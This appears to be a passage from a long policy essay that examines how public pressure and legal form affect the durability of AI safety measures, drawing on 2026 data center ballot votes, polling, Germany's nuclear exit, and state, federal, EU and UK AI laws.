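On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 restrictions or declarations of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there, such as Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

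In pollster Alex Lundry's tracker of 47 measures, the side favoring restrictions won 46 (*Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry 2026). Its share of the vote varied with the type of measure, which bears closely on the distortion argument. It averaged 81% in the ten places where the ballot only asked for an opinion on data centers, and 51% where the measure was a procedural rule that never mentioned them, such as a public vote on large developments.

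The only defeat was in the town of Harwood, North Dakota. Under the proposed rule, officials could not have approved a large industrial project until independent reviewers had examined it and residents had been able to speak at a hearing. Roughly three-quarters of the 430 people who voted opposed it. Of all the measures, this was the most like pre-release testing, because it required an outside examination before a decision. One small town proves little, and its voters may have been thinking about other industries. But across the 47 measures, people turned out to stop something they could picture and were much less sure about a process, as the slogan argument would lead us to expect.

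The ballot measures are a poor sample of the country because they drew only about 260,000 votes, in places where someone cared enough to get a question onto the ballot. But the exit polls in CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities opposed to a data center in their own community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Lundry puts opposition at 76%, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed.

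### One percent or 56 percent

It is harder to tell whether any of this decided votes, because the polls seem to contradict each other. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a *Newsweek* event that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." According to a headline on the *Tech Insider* (2026) page of EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the results, 56% had cited AI in their vote.

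The 56% matches the NBC News exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters could give the same ratings to other issues, and more did so for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Together with AI, these add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. Cygnal's 1% appears to come from a question that made people choose among options, as Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests. Most issues have to score low on a question like that. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

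Polls that used the same type of question agree with each other fairly well.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote (apparently one choice) | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in your vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor | 23% crucial, 33% major |
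| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions influence you | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, other half | First whether they influenced you at all, then how much | 33% said they did |

The last two rows come from an experiment that Lundry describes. TrueDot split its sample at random and changed only the question's wording, which changed the share of people who said data centers influenced them by 24 percentage points. Many people will say an issue mattered at least a little when a pollster asks how much it mattered, but fewer will do so when they can first say that it didn't. OpenAI paid for this survey and had an interest in a low number. But the 3% agrees with NBC's October poll, which Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites, and the random split makes the wording effect hard to dismiss.

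The questions also covered different subjects. Cygnal asked about AI, NBC asked about AI and data centers together, and TrueDot asked only about data centers. None of the questions measured how many voters cared about model testing.

In the repeal calculation, 1% to 3% is a much better estimate of the votes at risk than 56%, and is probably still too high. For example, in the CBS News poll, most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though, according to Reason, Trump was perhaps the only national politician speaking well of data centers.

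The results for individual candidates are mixed. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers," and Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising to halt new approvals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found similar positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. But Reason cites an analysis posted on social media which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Because many Democrats won, and for many reasons, neither these victories nor the analysis is strong evidence of how the issue affected the results.

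Campaign money achieved less than its donors had hoped. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it started in August 2025, and by spring 2026 claimed to have raised $140 million. It backed candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Culpepper's theory would predict this, because business money has much less influence once voters are paying attention. It would also predict that the same donors will do better in 2027, when legislative committees start writing the details of bills.

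### What voters asked for

The test of the distortion argument is whether the people who mobilized wanted the measures frontier safety policy usually contains: testing before release, reports to the government when something goes wrong, and protection of model weights against theft.

| What people wanted | Where it showed up | What it would do for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| No data center nearby | 40 of 41 local measures | Very little; companies can build elsewhere and train the same models |
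| Lower electricity bills | The top worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey | Nothing |
| Protection of jobs | Conversations with union members and students | Nothing directly |
| Protection of children | Coalition campaigns and state bills | Some, if the rules require companies to test their products |
| More regulation of AI's risks | Post-election polling | Possibly a great deal, but it names no measure |

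When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. University of Massachusetts researchers report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that 65% of Americans in their August 2026 survey opposed a data center in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% the quality of life nearby. Lundry also cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. If fear of advanced AI were behind the opposition, location should have mattered much less.

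Voters also said they wanted the technology regulated. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) polled 3,000 midterm voters and found that they favored more regulation against AI's risks and threats by 48 points, almost the same margin as for keeping data centers from raising energy costs. Navigator is a progressive pollster that set a progressive statement against a conservative one on each issue, so the margin depends on how it worded both. Respondents to Cygnal's Republican poll similarly put AI companies and data centers among the industries they most wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

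Specialists at the *Newsweek* event did ask for the things on the safety list. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, mentioned pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, and Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, wanted an agency able to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns, said that in his experience voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was moving out of their control. Similarly, TrueDot found that 28% said politicians who didn't listen had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centers themselves had.

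Leicht's prediction about content therefore held up well. The public energy around AI went into bills, land and jobs. His prediction about blame was not tested much, because safety advocates had not built the movement. Residents of towns like Wilmington, Ohio, built it, with no involvement from the small crowd outside Anthropic's office. They gathered signatures against four rezonings and overturned all of them with about 80% of the vote, months after the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed.

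The data center campaign demands something other than safety measures, but there is no good evidence so far that it has changed the content of those measures or taken their place. Pre-release testing grew during the same months as opposition to data centers. The clearer risk is that politicians who owe something to voters who oppose data centers could later pass a law about electricity prices and describe it as action on AI.

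### Germany's nuclear exit

In Germany, a mass movement against nuclear power won a technical argument, and the result lasted. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the utility never built it. Activists from the movement helped found the Green Party in 1980, and the Greens entered the national government in 1998. A 2002 law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity existing ones could produce, allowing each about 32 years of operation in total.

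After a change of government, Angela Merkel's center-right coalition amended that law in late 2010, extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors off the grid. Huge crowds demonstrated against nuclear power, and before the end of the month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had run for almost 58 years.

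The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. A separate ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and social scientists, advised phasing out nuclear power within a decade, and the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to do so in June 2011. This time the policy survived three national elections. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government extended the operation of the last three reactors by only three and a half months, until April 2023.

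By then, polls found that most Germans opposed the final reactor closures, but the policy evidently no longer depended on public support. The Greens were back in the cabinet and would accept only a short delay. The operators had spent a decade planning to close, and had stopped ordering fuel and training new staff. The movement's lasting contribution was to create a party that could block a reversal and to give companies enough time to adapt.

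Many experts think the policy they protected was a bad one. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear closures after Fukushima cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants ran more to replace the lost electricity. Supporters of the nuclear exit answer that it helped push Germany toward renewable energy, and that such an estimate can't settle how much a country should worry about an unlikely disaster or waste that stays dangerous for millennia.

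Part of that dispute is about values, and Germans were entitled to decide that they did not want to live with the risk of a meltdown. Closing the reactors before the coal plants is harder to defend. Germany set an end date for coal only in 2020, and chose 2038. A government that wanted both gone and cared mainly about lives would probably have closed the coal plants first. The movement demanded that reactors close, without specifying what would replace them. That demand was simple enough to hold the movement together for 40 years, but because it was so simple, it did not address whether coal should go first.

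### Naming a danger and choosing an instrument

By 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the American drug industry for more than two years, and his bill was in trouble. That July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Within three months Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill. It required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked before they could sell it, a standard that pharmacologists had urged at the hearings.

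Hardly anyone outside medicine had asked for controlled studies. The public wanted protection from dangerous drugs, and specialists already had a measure ready when that demand arose. The law let the agency decide what counted as a good study, so the agency could revise its standard as the science changed, as it has many times since, without anyone having to organize a new movement.

The German and American cases suggest that public pressure sets priorities when people demand action against a danger and leave the choice of measure to a body that can revise it later. Pressure distorts policy when people demand a specific measure, such as closing reactors, pausing AI development at a particular level of computing power or banning buildings above 25 megawatts. A fixed measure does less harm if its results are easy to see, because supporters can notice that it isn't working. It does more harm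 if it uses up money, time or political goodwill that a better measure needs, or if nobody can reverse it.

The 2026 midterms produced both kinds of pressure. Local measures specified a policy, which was reasonable because voters were deciding about their own land and bills. The large majorities who favored regulating AI's risks did not specify how to do it. Legislators could respond with testing, incident reports and better security for model weights, which voters would probably accept.

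They could also answer with something weaker, because public pressure fades before the details are written. Public anger had limits in 1962 too. Kefauver had started with drug prices, but a Senate committee removed his proposals to limit drug companies' patents before the thalidomide story broke. An attempt to restore them on the Senate floor that August failed, even though the public was demanding action on drugs. An AI law that passes because of public anger will still need definitions, thresholds and exemptions, and the people who write those will mostly hear from safety specialists and AI companies, as they did in 2023.

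## Whether passing a law makes AI policy last

Legislation is the usual remedy for fragile executive action, and both supporters and critics of Biden's AI order recommended it. Several legislatures have passed AI laws since 2024, with mixed results. Colorado replaced its law before any of the law's duties took effect. Britain's AI testing institute has outlasted the government that founded it, although no statute has ever established it.

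### What a statute adds

Repealing a federal law takes the same steps as passing one. The House and Senate must both approve the repeal by majority vote, and opponents in the Senate can usually block that vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to hold it. The president can then veto the repeal, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

These steps make a law hard to pass in the first place. After the midterms, Democrats had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count, with a few races still open. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would still need five Republican senators to bring it to a vote. To override a Trump veto, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for light regulation, since the president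 is likely to sign only a modest bill. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, but the number of votes needed doesn't depend on that preference.

Budget bills are an exception to the Senate's 60-vote rule and need only a simple majority, as long as their provisions concern taxes and spending. In 2025, Republicans tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws this way, and senators tied it to federal broadband money so that it would qualify. The parts of a statute that spend money are therefore easier to undo. For example, a hostile majority could cut off a testing agency's funds more easily than it could repeal a company's duty to report.

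Courts can also enforce a statute. If an official misses a deadline that Congress set, people harmed by the delay can often sue, whereas a president can drop a deadline set by executive order. And once companies have paid to comply with a law, repealing it saves them less.

### Laws that stay on the books and stop working

Passing a law does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out. In 1972 Congress passed an act creating the Office of Technology Assessment to give members of Congress expert advice on science. The office closed in 1995, after 23 years, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law.

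Declining to enforce a law can be a quicker way to stop it. In April 2024, large majorities in both parties passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law, and he kept renewing that instruction until a deal closed a year later. The ban, unlike the AI order, had passed Congress, but it still had no effect for a year because enforcing laws is the president's job.

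Legislators can also delay the date a law takes effect, and a higher level of government can override it. Both have happened, or nearly happened, to AI laws.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States. It covered discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but not catastrophic risks. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, companies had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the impact of high-risk systems, run a risk-management program and report problems to the attorney general.

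Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law and immediately joined those calling for changes. Two attempts to rewrite it failed, and the legislature then moved its start from February to June 30, 2026. Polis also backed the Republican plan to stop states regulating AI for ten years, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes. That federal plan would have disabled Colorado's law.

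In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by pushing developers to discriminate (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* accurately describes this as the court blocking the state, but omits that the state was among those who had asked for the delay. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in a motion to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

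No court ruled on whether the law was constitutional. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and many industries that use AI for important decisions are exempt. EPIC, which supported the original law, objected that the replacement removes many of its safety and testing requirements.

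The law failed without a change of government. The same governor signed both versions, and his party controlled the legislature throughout. The law imposed duties on thousands of ordinary businesses that used AI, including banks and employers, and all of them had reason to complain during the two years between its signing and its start date. The delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also let them lobby before anyone had benefited from the law and could defend it.

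### California's two bills

California's first attempt to regulate the most advanced models was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut down the models they controlled, and that the attorney general could have sued them over harm or an imminent threat. The summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, a new regulatory board and a public computing cluster.

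The fight over SB 1047 was unusually public for technical legislation. Advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill, and Hollywood actors and prominent AI researchers backed it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees warning of dangers as severe as human extinction. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly resisted the bill. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it.

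California's SB 1047 passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in its first vote there and cleared both houses in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The first Senate vote was well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature, which has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, did not try. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that the bill had "inspired a national movement". That description was generous, because the campaign had won over celebrities, researchers and legislators but had not organized enough voters to make the veto risky for Newsom.

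Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also set up a working group led by three academics and policy experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and, after taking comments, the final version in June. The group recommended that developers disclose more, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders check what companies claim.

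Wiener turned much of this into SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
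| Penalties | State could sue over harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules |
| Oversight | A new board | Existing state offices |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 mainly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing. Some of the same advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. Most of the largest developers had already published safety frameworks of some kind, so the law made a voluntary practice mandatory while requiring little extra work from them.

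Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also leaves out the small, specialized models he had worried about. But it dropped the liability, audit and shutdown provisions, which companies had fought hardest. The experts' report gave him a respectable basis for signing a milder law. But he had commissioned the report because of the public fight over SB 1047, so expert access alone can't account for SB 53.

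### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed amendments in its next session.

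The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with California's law. Starting January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators voted on the weaker text, but the governor and the bill's sponsors had settled its terms in private after the public debate was over.

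Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law starts in 2027 and the audits in 2028. Because companies were already complying with California's law, Illinois could add one duty to a familiar structure, which is easier than asking for a whole new system. The audits have not begun, though, and Colorado's experience shows that a legal duty can be changed before it takes effect.

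### Attempts to override the states

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so one act of Congress could cancel the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois AI laws without any of those states repealing its law.

Congress has tried and failed several times to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. After the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, Republican leaders looked that November for another bill to carry similar language, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the annual defense bill, but its final version left the language out.

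Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws himself. His order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state's law.

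EPIC is an advocate in this dispute, but its main legal point is sound. An executive order is not a federal statute and can't displace state law by itself. An agency can do so only with authority from Congress, and the courts would decide whether the commission has it. By the end of November 2026 no court had accepted the theory. The order could still make a state's law expensive to defend, as the Colorado suit did, but it did not deter most states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the president's warning, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

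The serious threat to state laws is therefore a federal statute, even one that safety advocates might otherwise want. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the override. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

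State legislators are the constituency that the 2023 order lacked. They hold office in every congressional district, and many know their members of Congress. A federal override takes away their power, so they have a reason to oppose it whatever they think about AI.

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Those are the central subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the Act's effect on those laws would depend largely on how courts interpreted "new."

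On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that goes further to protect the states. It calls for *floor preemption*, in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. A *ceiling* would cancel stricter laws as well. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, for example, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline but shorten California's 15 days to seven. A ceiling would set the deadline at seven days in both states.

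A federal floor that left stricter state laws in place would make the policy more durable, because opponents would have to repeal both federal and state laws. It would also give companies less reason to support the bill, since many of them want one national rule instead of several. Republicans, whose votes the bill needs in the Senate, have mostly wanted to override state laws for the same reason.

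### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

On September 29, 2026, the day six AI companies signed their accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Trump's June order only invited developers to provide access, for up to 30 days.

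Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He added that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

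That last complaint has some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to adopt it on the day he presented it. Cruz's objection blocked only this shortcut, so the bill could still pass the usual way, but he also controlled the committee it would normally have to go through.

He said he was working on a different bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. On the day of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

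Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills passed the Senate that week, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. They fit the "Secret Congress" thesis because few voters will ever hear of them. Mandatory AI testing had become too prominent to pass unnoticed, and it did not yet have enough votes to pass openly.

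Democrats will control Senate committees from January, which removes one obstacle. They will still need five Republican votes to end debate, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article the same day, is only one. The rules that now prevent supporters from passing a testing law would also protect it from a later majority if it passed.

### Europe's law, partly postponed

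The European Union's AI Act had a much longer public history than any American measure. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the directly elected European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Most of the argument took place between companies, advocacy groups and national governments. France proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded during those months. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the law could kill the company.

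Opposition to the EU AI Act continued after it passed. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and the Trump administration lobbied against implementing it. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar rules for AI built into products such as medical devices now start in August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

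The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

To delay parts of the AI Act, the EU had to pass a second law, which both the Parliament and the member states had to approve. Opponents therefore had to specify which parts they wanted to postpone and win votes for the delay, and they got less than a general pause. In the United States, an executive order had required developers to report on their models, and the next president ended that duty by signing another order.

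Colorado and the EU postponed the same kind of duty, one that covered a wide range of businesses using AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The rules that have stayed on schedule, in Europe and California, apply to a few very large developers. They may have stayed on schedule because fewer companies have a reason to fight them, or because the largest developers can easily afford to comply. These developers have also had only a few months to learn how strictly the European Commission will use its powers, so some resistance may still come.

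### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI testing institute began in early 2023 as a £100 million taskforce under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It is part of a government department and no statute requires it to exist, so Labour could have closed it after winning the July 2024 election, but chose to keep it.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus points out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, so its remit had narrowed. Testing models for dangerous capabilities remained central to its work. The renaming came days after an AI summit in Paris at which the American vice president had criticized "hand-wringing about safety". The American government's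 position probably influenced the change more than Labour's election victory seven months earlier.

This case is a fairly easy test of whether expert-made policy survives a change of party. Labour had not attacked the institute, and the party's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, so the new government wanted more AI safety policy than the old one did. In the repeal calculation, its gain from closing the institute was close to zero or negative.

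Labour has not passed the promised law, although it had a large majority in Parliament and had put the promise to voters. Meanwhile, the office created without a mandate carried on. A government still has to find the time and the will to pass a law it promised in its manifesto, whereas an office that already has staff and a budget continues unless someone decides to stop it.

### The cases side by side

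The table sorts the cases by legal form and by whether a prominent public fight preceded adoption. None of the cases involved a mass movement.

| | Adopted fairly quietly | Publicly contested before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive action** | 2023 US order: revoked after 448 days<br>US institute: survived a change of party, renamed twice<br>UK institute: survived a change of party, renamed once | No AI safety measure fits |
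| **Statute** | Colorado's 2024 law: replaced before it took effect<br>California's SB 53: in force<br>Illinois's SB 315: starts in 2027 | EU AI Act: in force, partly postponed<br>New York's RAISE Act: weakened before its start in 2027<br>California's SB 1047: passed, then vetoed |

A few cases are enough to show that executive measures do not always fall and that laws do not always last. The two institutes survived a change of governing party without a statute, and Colorado's statute failed under the same governing party.

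It is much harder to say whether statutes last longer on average. The next president had promised to cancel the 2023 order, but no law in the table has come under a government that had promised to repeal it. Each of the four American states still had the governor who signed its law, and Europe's 2024 elections strengthened the right without producing a majority for repeal.

The laws are also very new. On December 5, 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 338 days. Biden's order lasted 448 days, which SB 53 will not match until late March 2027. Adding the time since the EU Act entered into force in August 2024 gives a little over three years of combined experience with such laws. If they had a 20% chance of repeal each year, which would make them quite fragile, the chance of seeing no repeals in three years would still be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The absence of a repeal so far is therefore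 almost no evidence that the laws are safe.

Some of the placements are debatable too. Colorado's law drew some opposition before it passed, although most of the fight came later. If it moved one column to the right, every contested law in the table would have lost something and every quiet one would be intact. Support for quiet policymaking should not depend so heavily on one doubtful classification. The contested bills were also more demanding, and a bill that exposes companies to lawsuits will attract more opposition than one that requires them to publish a document. The content of the contested bills may explain both the opposition and the losses.

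Because the empty cell leaves no publicly contested executive measure to compare, the table also can't separate the effect of having a statute from the effect of having fought for one in public. Foster's model suggests that the public fight may matter more, because groups strong enough to pass a law are often still there to defend it. California will provide a small test in January 2027, when Newsom's successor takes office. A better test would require a government that won office after campaigning against an AI law and then had to find the votes to repeal it.

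## Public authorization without a mass movement

Organizing voters takes years, and the people who organize may want something other than AI testing, as the data center votes showed. A government can also seek public authorization without a campaign by inviting written comments, surveying a random sample of people after they have studied the subject, or asking citizens chosen by lot to write recommendations.

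### Open comment

Public comment is a routine part of American rulemaking. After an agency publishes a draft rule, anyone can submit comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and the agency must respond to the significant ones before it issues the final rule.

An agency may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, because comments are not votes. One engineer's letter about a faulty threshold can matter more than ten thousand copies of a form letter. Governments also ask for comments before they have drafted anything, and they usually have no duty to answer those comments.

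*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three requests of this looser kind. In February 2024 a Commerce Department agency, acting under Biden's order, asked for views on open-weight models. It received 326 comments, about one for every million Americans, and 241 of them came from individuals. Australia's discussion paper on responsible AI drew 510 submissions. Colombia's consultation on an AI roadmap drew 73, of which 42 came from academics. None of the governments publicized its request widely, and the paper found little sign that officials had used the answers. That July, the American agency recommended against restricting open models for the time being, as many anonymous commenters had urged. But Meta and other companies had too, so the match doesn't show that the public had any effect.

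Public comment is weak authorization because commenters are self-selected. The rulemaking procedure legally protects a final rule from quick repeal, and that protection would be just as strong if nobody had commented.

### Deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll* is meant to measure what the public would think about a subject if people had time to study it. James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the method in 1988. Organizers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials and divide them at random into small groups. The groups discuss the proposals and question a panel of experts. Then everyone answers the original survey again. A control group that skips the discussions shows whether opinions would have changed anyway. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and organizers report the results as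 percentages. The Stanford lab has held more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

One deliberation, in October 2025, dealt with the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which the state was then trying to rewrite. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or use it. The Colorado sample was so small that if 60% of 52 randomly chosen people favored a rule, the true share in the state could plausibly be from 47% to 73%.

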